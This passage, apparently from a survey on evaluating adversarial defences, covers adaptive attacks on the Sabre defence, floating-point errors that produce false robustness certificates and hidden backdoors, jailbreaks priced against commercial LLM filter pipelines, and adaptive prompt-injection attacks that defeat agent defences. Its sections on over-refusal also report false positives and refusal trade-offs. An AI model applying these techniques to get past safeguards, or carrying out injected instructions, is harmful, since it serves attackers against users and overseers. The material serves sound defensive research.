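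- On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.
- Accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under a single-step attack.
- The paper gave ordinary adversarial training about 30% robust accuracy on MNIST, although earlier work had measured roughly 90%.

Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 guidelines and a screenshot of the paper, and GPT-4 correctly explained the first two problems. However, the prompt specified which paragraph or figure to look at.

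The cause was one line of code. Sabre's preprocessor was differentiable, but the evaluation wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper, and accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The developers then released three revisions, and Carlini attacked each of them:

| Version | Developers' change | Carlini's change to the attack | Result |
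|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Added a rounding step | Applied BPDA to the rounding | Attack success of 21% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third | Rounded to eight levels | Skipped the rounding while searching | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | Removed the rounding | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

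The second version's rounding step was meant to be differentiable, but its gradient had the wrong sign. Between jumps, its output was a whole number minus a small multiple of the input, so it sloped slightly downwards even though the staircase as a whole went up. As a result, PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. On MNIST, the attack's 21% success rate was worse for the defender than the 13% that a 2017 study had reported for rounding alone.

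The developers replied that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which would explain its higher accuracy under attack. But an attacker can always submit the original input unchanged, so an attack that raises accuracy has failed as a test. The developers also said that by "adaptive attacks" they meant choosing the best of several standard attacks for each input, and that designing one for Sabre was outside the paper's scope. They excluded gradient-free attacks too, because their threat model covered only attackers who use gradients. Carlini answers that an attacker who can calculate gradients can also use attacks that don't need them.

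It is still unclear which code produced the published figures. The developers first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre and that they had accidentally left it out of the release. They later said that the fourth version, without rounding, matched the original experiments. In the developers' own PGD test, that version had 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the paper had reported 93%. Carlini does not know why reversing the steps worked, and suggests that retraining may have made the gradients point backwards.

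### Scoring saved inputs with a separate script

For the third version of Sabre, Carlini removed the rounding during the search and restored it to score the results. An evaluator who edits a defence in this way can easily forget to undo the edit, or leave some other trace of the attack in the scoring code. It is safer to save the attacked inputs to disk and score them with a separate script, which should do four things:

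1. Load the original inputs, the attacked inputs and the correct labels.
2. Check that each attacked input is within the limit, measured from the original, and has valid pixel values.
3. Run the unedited defence on each attacked input in its normal operating mode, with fresh random numbers.
4. Apply the success criterion that the evaluator chose before the attack.

The second step would have caught the error that Fort found in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The third step guards against counting a lucky random draw as a success, as happened in an evaluation of DiffPure.

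Saved inputs also let other people check a result without rerunning the attack. Carlini sent Sabre's developers a list of adversarial examples for the fourth version, but they did not test them despite several requests. Anyone could easily run such a check with the one-line script that Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release. But a scoring script can only confirm or reject the adversarial examples it is given. If the attack was too weak to find them, the script will output a high robustness score, so evaluators still need the other checks.

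### When a proof does not cover the running program

A robustness certificate is a proof that covers every change up to a certain radius, so it avoids the problem of weak attacks. But the proof usually applies to a mathematical model of the network that calculates with exact real numbers. The running program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and rounds the result of each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1 in both.

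Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute certificates from MIPVerify, a program that is supposed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They took 64 certified images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they made tiny random changes to the permitted picture that came closest to fooling the network. They tried this on five implementations of the same network and found adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

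In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for the smallest change to each image that fooled an MNIST network, without darkening the images. They then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust to changes of that size. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). These examples lie at the very edge of the certified radius, and the measured size of each change was rounded. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, they also used a stricter rule that allowed for this rounding. The highest attack success rate then fell from 23.24% to 0.16%, so rounding in the measurement caused much of the apparent failure.

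Randomised smoothing can fail by a much wider margin. This method adds random noise to many copies of an input and gives the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies get that answer, the certified radius is

```
r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier for a single number x that answers 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic the answer would always be 1. With rounding, it is almost always 1 if x is a noisy copy of a, but often 0 if x is a noisy copy of something else. For a = 210/255, the method certified a radius of 1.26 around a. Yet the smoothed classifier gave a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

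Voráček and Hein extended the idea to a classifier that sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes. Every image had a certified radius of 3 but also had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They designed this classifier to fail, and they warn that a dishonest company could use the same trick to pass a safety test if it knew the test images in advance. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, correcting for rounding made little difference.

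Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same contrast between ordinary and tampered networks. Murray studied a certifier that bounds how fast the top class's lead over each other class can shrink as the input changes. If that rate is at most L, the certifier accepts an input at radius ε when its lead is greater than L × ε. The certifier calculates exactly, but the network it certifies rounds its results. In ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray also searched the test images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3 and found none.

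Murray then added a million to every value in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in floating-point arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and at least 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

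Rounding therefore seems to be a small problem for people who certify a network they trained themselves, but a serious one for people who certify somebody else's. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker who supplies the network could hide backdoors that depend on how the computer does its arithmetic. One network with such a backdoor had 98.11% accuracy on a graphics processor when it classified images ten at a time and 0.11% when it classified them singly. All ten verifier set-ups they tested detected that backdoor but missed two others. One of these depended on numerical precision and worked as intended, while the other did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried.

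It is tempting to allow for rounding by reducing every certified radius slightly. Jin and colleagues show that no fixed reduction is safe, because the error depends on the model and the data, and they could still attack some linear classifiers after subtracting 0.1. Researchers have proposed several better repairs:

- Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value, and reports the lowest possible radius. Jin and colleagues' attack on random linear classifiers then never succeeded.
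- Voráček and Hein give a corrected smoothing procedure that takes almost no extra time for ordinary digital images.
- Murray adds a bound on the network's rounding errors to the lead that an input needs. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, and so far it handles only fairly simple networks.
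- Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's numbers to a coarse grid, so that rounding errors are too small to change the result.

Another approach is to verify the program's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines general software verifiers and notes that they do not scale well to large networks.

Szász and colleagues don't offer a fix, but they expect that any practical one will have to assume a particular precision and order of operations. A certificate should therefore specify the hardware and software it applies to. The certifier can also contain errors. Murray used a proof checker to verify the theory behind the new method, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has not been formally proved correct.

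## Language models guarded by safety filters

Companies that offer language models over the internet usually surround them with filters, arranged much like Gmail's scanner. The typical attacker is a user who wants help that the model should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. An input that gets such help is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across many harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe because an attacker can reuse it throughout a harmful project that takes many exchanges with the model.

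### Four safeguards and one criterion

A model together with its filters is a safeguard pipeline. A request typically goes through these steps:

1. An input filter reads the request, sometimes with the earlier conversation, and blocks it if it looks harmful.
2. The model, which its developers have trained to refuse harmful requests, either refuses or writes an answer.
3. An output filter reads the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful.
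4. Account monitoring keeps track of how often each user triggers the filters, and the company can ban users who do so repeatedly.

The attacker succeeds if a useful harmful answer reaches them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this as a condition with three parts, which in slightly simplified notation is

```
success = [ F_in(P) = 0 ] and [ F_out(M(P)) = 0 ] and [ J(G, M(P)) = 1 ]
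```

- P is the attacker's prompt, and M(P) is the model's answer to it.
- F_in and F_out are 1 if the input or output filter blocks the text, and 0 otherwise.
- G is the attacker's goal, and J is a judge that returns 1 if the answer serves that goal.

As with a classifier and its detector, an attack succeeds only if the same input defeats every part of the system. A prompt that gets past both filters but receives a harmless answer is a failed attack.

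The formula leaves out account monitoring, which depends on a user's whole history. Suppose each attempt made while developing a jailbreak has a 20% chance of triggering a filter, and the company bans an account after five triggers. An account then lasts 25 attempts on average, so a jailbreak that takes 500 attempts to develop uses up about 20 accounts. An evaluator who only runs the finished jailbreak would miss this obstacle.

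### Old jailbreaks against whole pipelines

Most developers of jailbreaks had tested them on a model without filters. Xin and colleagues took ten published attacks and seven models, and checked the attack prompts and the models' answers with six filters, one filter at a time. They used 417 harmful requests. These are some of their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model:

| Attack | Success against the model alone | Unflagged by OpenAI's moderation filter | Unflagged by LlamaGuard | Unflagged by o3 |
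|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| Adaptive Attacks | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 29% | 26% | 2% |

LlamaGuard is a language model trained to classify harmful text, and o3 is a general reasoning model that the researchers used for the same job. Four of these attacks almost always worked against Mistral-7B on its own. But their prompts were often easy to recognise, because the attacks had searched only for text that would fool the model. At least one filter could detect nearly every attack, and Xin and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the practical danger.

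"At least one filter" is a generous standard, since it lets the defender choose the best filter for each attack afterwards. One of the six, PromptGuard, caught almost everything but also flagged all 417 harmless prompts on similar topics. LlamaGuard did much better on ordinary prompts, catching 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 6% of the harmless ones, while o3 caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%.

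The last three columns of the table count every prompt that neither filtering stage flagged, even if the model refused to help, so they are not success rates either. If an attack fools the model on a share a of requests and a share b goes unflagged, both happen on at least a + b − 1 of requests (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. AutoDAN's true success rate against Mistral-7B with LlamaGuard is therefore between 11% and 13%, but DrAttack's could be anywhere from 0% to 26%.

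More importantly, these attacks were designed without the filters in mind, like the oblivious attacks that made image detectors look so effective. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that stopped every standard attack but let 71% through when the attacks were designed to beat the whole pipeline. Testing the model alone had overstated what attackers could do, but testing the filters with old attacks understated it.

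### Counting the harmless requests too

A filter's false positives matter more for a chatbot than for most image classifiers, because nearly all of its users are harmless. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured both kinds of error on a complete, if very small, pipeline. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability in answer to a question chosen by the developer, here whether a text is harmful. The researchers placed it around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and compared three set-ups:

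| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered, out of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Jev blocks prompts that score 0.5 or more | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Tiered filtering | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

In the tiered set-up, Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. Only 79 of the 970 prompts scored in between. For these, the model wrote an answer, which Jev then judged. This step let through some harmless questions, such as "What is suicide?", that the simple filter had blocked.

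Neither filter is better on both counts, so a developer has to decide how many harmless requests to refuse for each harmful answer prevented. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, one in 1,000 of them is harmful, and the rates in the table apply. The simple filter would prevent about 700 harmful answers a day and refuse about 96,000 more harmless requests than the model alone. The real number of refusals would probably be much lower, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but are not. The result also depended on the source of the harmful prompts, as the simple filter let through 2 of 520 from AdvBench, an older and more blatant collection, but 15 of 200 from XSTest.

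The comparison also depends on the thresholds. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the simple filter's threshold to 0.765, both versions refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, and the simple filter let through 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with 5.6% for the tiered version. Retuning the tiered version reduced its share to 3.9%, but they had chosen those thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the tiered version's advantage disappeared, and both versions refused 14.0% of harmless prompts despite being tuned to refuse at most 10%.

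The researchers counted a prompt as "answered" if the system returned anything other than a refusal, and they detected refusals by searching for 14 phrases. They read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 34 were harmful. At that rate, about 450 of the 527 answers would be harmful. The model could also write no more than 120 tokens (roughly 90 words), which leaves little room for detailed help. The study therefore shows how often the pipeline declined to answer, but is weaker evidence of how much harm it prevented.

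The prompts were also fixed, so nobody tried to rephrase a blocked request. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and Zhang (2026) did attack Jev with 50 variants, but without a model behind it. Jev resisted well on tasks with a clear rule but was weaker on those that required an overall judgement. In the phishing test, forged content got 19–29% of previously flagged emails past Jev. Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests, more than any other system they tested.

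Public rankings have begun to combine the two kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that is a weighted average of a model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models without safety classifiers, so the ranking compares some pipelines with some bare models. This is a fair way to compare what a determined attacker can get, since anyone who runs an open model can leave out the filters. It is less informative about a business that runs an open model for its customers behind its own filter.

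### What government testers could see and switch off

An outsider can attack a commercial pipeline through the public service, but often can't tell which safeguard stopped an attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic have described giving much more access to government testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its Claude models.

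| | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Prototypes that were not public | Several early versions of the classifiers, then later ones |
| Models | Versions with some guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully guarded |
| Live signals | The written reasoning of its monitoring models | Classifier scores |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules |

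OpenAI also let the testers switch off selected safeguards, and disabled its system for banning accounts. As with image defences, removing parts can make an attack easier to find. Anthropic explains that testers could first develop an attack against an unprotected model, then refine it against versions with stronger and stronger safeguards. The classifier scores could guide this search, much as a loss function would.

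Testing a safeguard on its own can also reveal a weakness that the other safeguards normally hide. In the example described earlier, the model's own refusals hid the failure of the text-only guardrail. Such a weakness could become serious later, for instance if the company loosens another filter to reduce false positives.

Some faults appear only in the complete product. OpenAI singles out end-to-end testing as especially useful because UK AISI found configurations that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. More thorough testing of the classifiers would not have revealed these configurations.

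CAISI found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

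Neither company published a success rate for its filters, but both described what the testers found. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in its product, policy enforcement and classifier training. Anthropic reports that testers found several ways to disguise harmful material so that it got past its classifiers. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not just that one example.

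By the end of the work with OpenAI, testers needed sophisticated techniques to get a universal jailbreak past all the filters, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI infers that it would probably notice a real attacker and eventually ban them. This is plausible, but the tests could not confirm it because bans were switched off. Whether it holds depends on how quickly the company acts on flags and how easily an attacker can open new accounts.

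### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

UK AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the later one required a new jailbreak and over seven hours of expert effort, about 40 times as much. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

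These are only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Even on well-defended systems, forbidden help was often much easier to get on other subjects, partly because some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were hardest to protect because users can disable the filters and train away the refusals.

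More capable models were not reliably safer in a public attack competition, where differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can make a pipeline weaker if it can process a language or encoding that the model monitoring it cannot. Upgrading one part of a pipeline is therefore a reason to retest the whole pipeline.

Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's human experts still found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

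### Putting a price on a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked models from four companies through their public APIs, so the companies' own filters were in place. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

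The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested them in three stages, separately for each model and area:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
2. Try it on 24 others, and again continue if it works on at least half.
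3. Try it on all 72, and call it universal if it works on at least 75%.

Their definition of success was much stricter than the Jev study's. Automated graders checked that an answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. On 600 answers labelled by people, the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The jailbreak count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The graders did not check whether the harmful details were correct.

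These were the results for the newest models they tested, in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |

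A jailbreak counts here if it was universal in at least one of the five areas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. The technical results contradict this, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Average spending is also not quite what an attacker would pay. Someone who needs only one jailbreak can stop at the first, but has to make sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate this cost as

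```
cost = c · [ 8 + s·(103 − 8) ] · (1 / w) · r
```

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- 8 is the number of requests in a quick first test, and s is the share of combinations that pass it.
- 103 is the number of requests needed to confirm that a combination meets the 75% standard.
- w is the average chance that a combination passes both tests, so 1/w is the number an attacker expects to try.
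- r is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and larger if many are variations on one idea.

The last term accounts for near-duplicates, which tend to succeed or fail together and so make the first success harder to find. For example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the quick test and 2% pass both. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts for each of 50 combinations, for a total of about $44. If r is 2, the cost doubles to about $88.

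By this measure, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. In biology, however, the random search found none for either model. An attacker who skipped the quick test and ran the full test on every combination would have paid $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Changing the assumptions altered the prices but not the ranking of the models.

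Timm and colleagues give the cost as more than $14,200 where the search found nothing. This figure is a statistical lower limit, not a measured price. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 do. Among 100 million combinations, there could still be as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to an attacker who picks combinations at random, and the expert's informed choices did much better than random ones on the weaker models. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in some area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

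The researchers also left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, for example, although UK AISI's experts had found one for cyber requests. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between the two tests, but a model that withstands 1,500 prepared attacks can also fail against a person who learns from each attempt. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence that the two weaker pipelines were poorly defended than that the other two were secure.

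Both the leaderboard and UK AISI link the strongest results to companies that had added several layers of safeguards and spent a long time testing and repairing them. Neither evaluation removed the layers one at a time, so the results cannot show which layers were responsible.

### What cost adds to a success rate

Two pipelines with the same average attack success rate can differ in how many attacks an attacker must try to find a universal jailbreak, which works on every request. In an imaginary example, two pipelines are each tested with 100 attacks on 100 harmful requests. Every attack works on five requests against the first pipeline, while five attacks work on every request against the second and the other 95 never work. Both have an attack success rate of 5%, but only the second has a universal jailbreak, and an attacker who tries the attacks in random order will find one after about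 17 attacks on average.

The time an attack takes can also show progress when the final success rate does not change. UK AISI's testers eventually broke both systems in their comparison, so a record of success or failure alone would have scored them the same. But one took 10 minutes to break and the other took seven hours, and a longer search gives defenders more chances to detect the attacker through account monitoring.

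For newer models, most published figures are still success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological requests with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of at least one successful chemical request against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. These rates do not measure whether any of the attacks would keep working across a whole project, so they cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's prices.

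The price of a jailbreak is also an imperfect measure of robustness. FAR.AI's figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the attacker's time or any banned accounts, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Even $14,200 is little to a government or a well-funded criminal group, so the figure has to be compared with what a jailbreak is worth to the attacker.

The price also applies only to whoever finds the jailbreak first. Once somebody publishes it, others can use it for almost nothing until the company fixes the weakness. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would take this into account by grading each jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy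 it is to use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026).

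## Defences against prompt injection in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by reading web pages, sending email or editing files. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the ingredients of a pancake recipe from a website onto a shopping list, and someone has left a comment under the recipe asking AI assistants to add a pineapple. The comment is a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an agent reads and intended to divert it from its user's task. The injection succeeds if the agent adds the pineapple. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim, and the attacker only needs to write something that the agent will read.

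Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it to SQL injection, in which a website treats a visitor's text as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text. The same solution can't be used inside the model because ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data.

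### Scoring the completed action

An evaluator of the shopping agent could record whether a detector flagged the comment, whether the agent started to follow it, or whether a pineapple ended up on the list. Only the last shows whether the attack succeeded. A detector may miss a comment that the agent then ignores, or flag one after the agent has acted on it. An agent may start to follow the comment and then give up.

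Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, measured how often agents start and how often they finish. They ran web agents on private copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker could post issues and comments but could not alter the rest of the site. In each of 84 tests, a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether it had left its user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end. These are some of the results:

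| Agent | Started the injected task | Completed it | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with web pages marked as low-priority text | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1, with web pages marked as low-priority text | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Across all set-ups, agents started the injected task in 16% to 86% of tests and completed it in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", because the agents often got lost or clicked on the wrong thing. The second row has the lowest rate of completed attacks, at 0%, but this is poor evidence that the defence worked, because that agent started more injected tasks than the one above it and completed far fewer of its user's tasks.

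The completion rate measures the harm an agent does now, and the starting rate gives some warning of what a more competent agent might do. In *SIR* (2026), which tested newer agents, an automated attack got Claude Opus 4.6 to complete the attacker's goal in 30 of 50 cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 12. In 53 of these 58 successes the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the requested work might notice nothing. The attacks differ from those in *WASP*, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

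Evaluators can also reduce the effect of an agent's incompetence by making the attacker's goal easier to carry out. *WebTrap* (2026) gives each dangerous action a simplified interface, so that an agent does not count as safe merely because it could not operate a complicated form.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Most developers of prompt-injection defences had tested them on a fixed collection of injections, written before the defence existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences adaptively. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. They use four approaches:

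| Approach | Defences |
|---|---|
| Add instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Rely on something the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel, MELON |

For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed from four kinds:

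- A gradient attack adjusts the words of a prompt using the model's gradients. The researchers consider such attacks on text unreliable and used this one only against RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks. It ran 32 sessions per case, with five attempts in each, and learned from the scores.
- A search attack keeps a varied pool of candidates, which one language model rewrites and another scores from 1 to 10. It could send the defended system up to 800 queries.
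- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The jailbreak defences failed almost completely. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers 100% of the time, and the gradient attack beat RPO 96% of the time. Two of the models trained against prompt injection did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated office, travel and banking tools, but the search attack raised it to 96%.

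Nasr and colleagues tested the remaining injection defences, apart from Data Sentinel, on AgentDojo with several models. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the injected task. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed injection with the search attack:

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
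|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, while the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models they tested. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but with Gemini it nearly halved the share of user tasks completed.

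The results for GPT-5 Mini show why the fixed attack was a poor test. The attack never succeeded against this model, even without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced that to about half, which may be real protection, although the researchers expect a bigger search to succeed against GPT-5 Mini too.

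At least one human attacker succeeded in every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the search attack also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search attack. Some defences gave no sign of helping against people. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% against the same model with PromptGuard. That comparison covers only one pair of tasks, so it does not show that PromptGuard made the agent less safe.

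### A good criterion with a weak attack

DataSentinel evaluates its defence end to end, counting an attack as successful only if it evades the detector and also makes the main model perform a different task. The detector gives a language model a secret key and some untrusted text, and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text. If the model fails, the detector flags the text as an injection. DataSentinel tests hand-designed adaptive attacks and a gradient attack, and reports that the detector missed almost nothing.

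Nasr and colleagues kept the end-to-end criterion but used a different attack. Their reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed the detector in every case and redirected the model from one text-classification task to another, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Early in training, all of the attacker's attempts scored badly, and its scores improved suddenly after it found a few that partly worked. An evaluator who stopped before then would have concluded that the defence was strong. An end-to-end criterion is necessary, but it can only count the successful attacks that the search finds.

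A defence's measured robustness also depends on how much the attacker knows about it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. With Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

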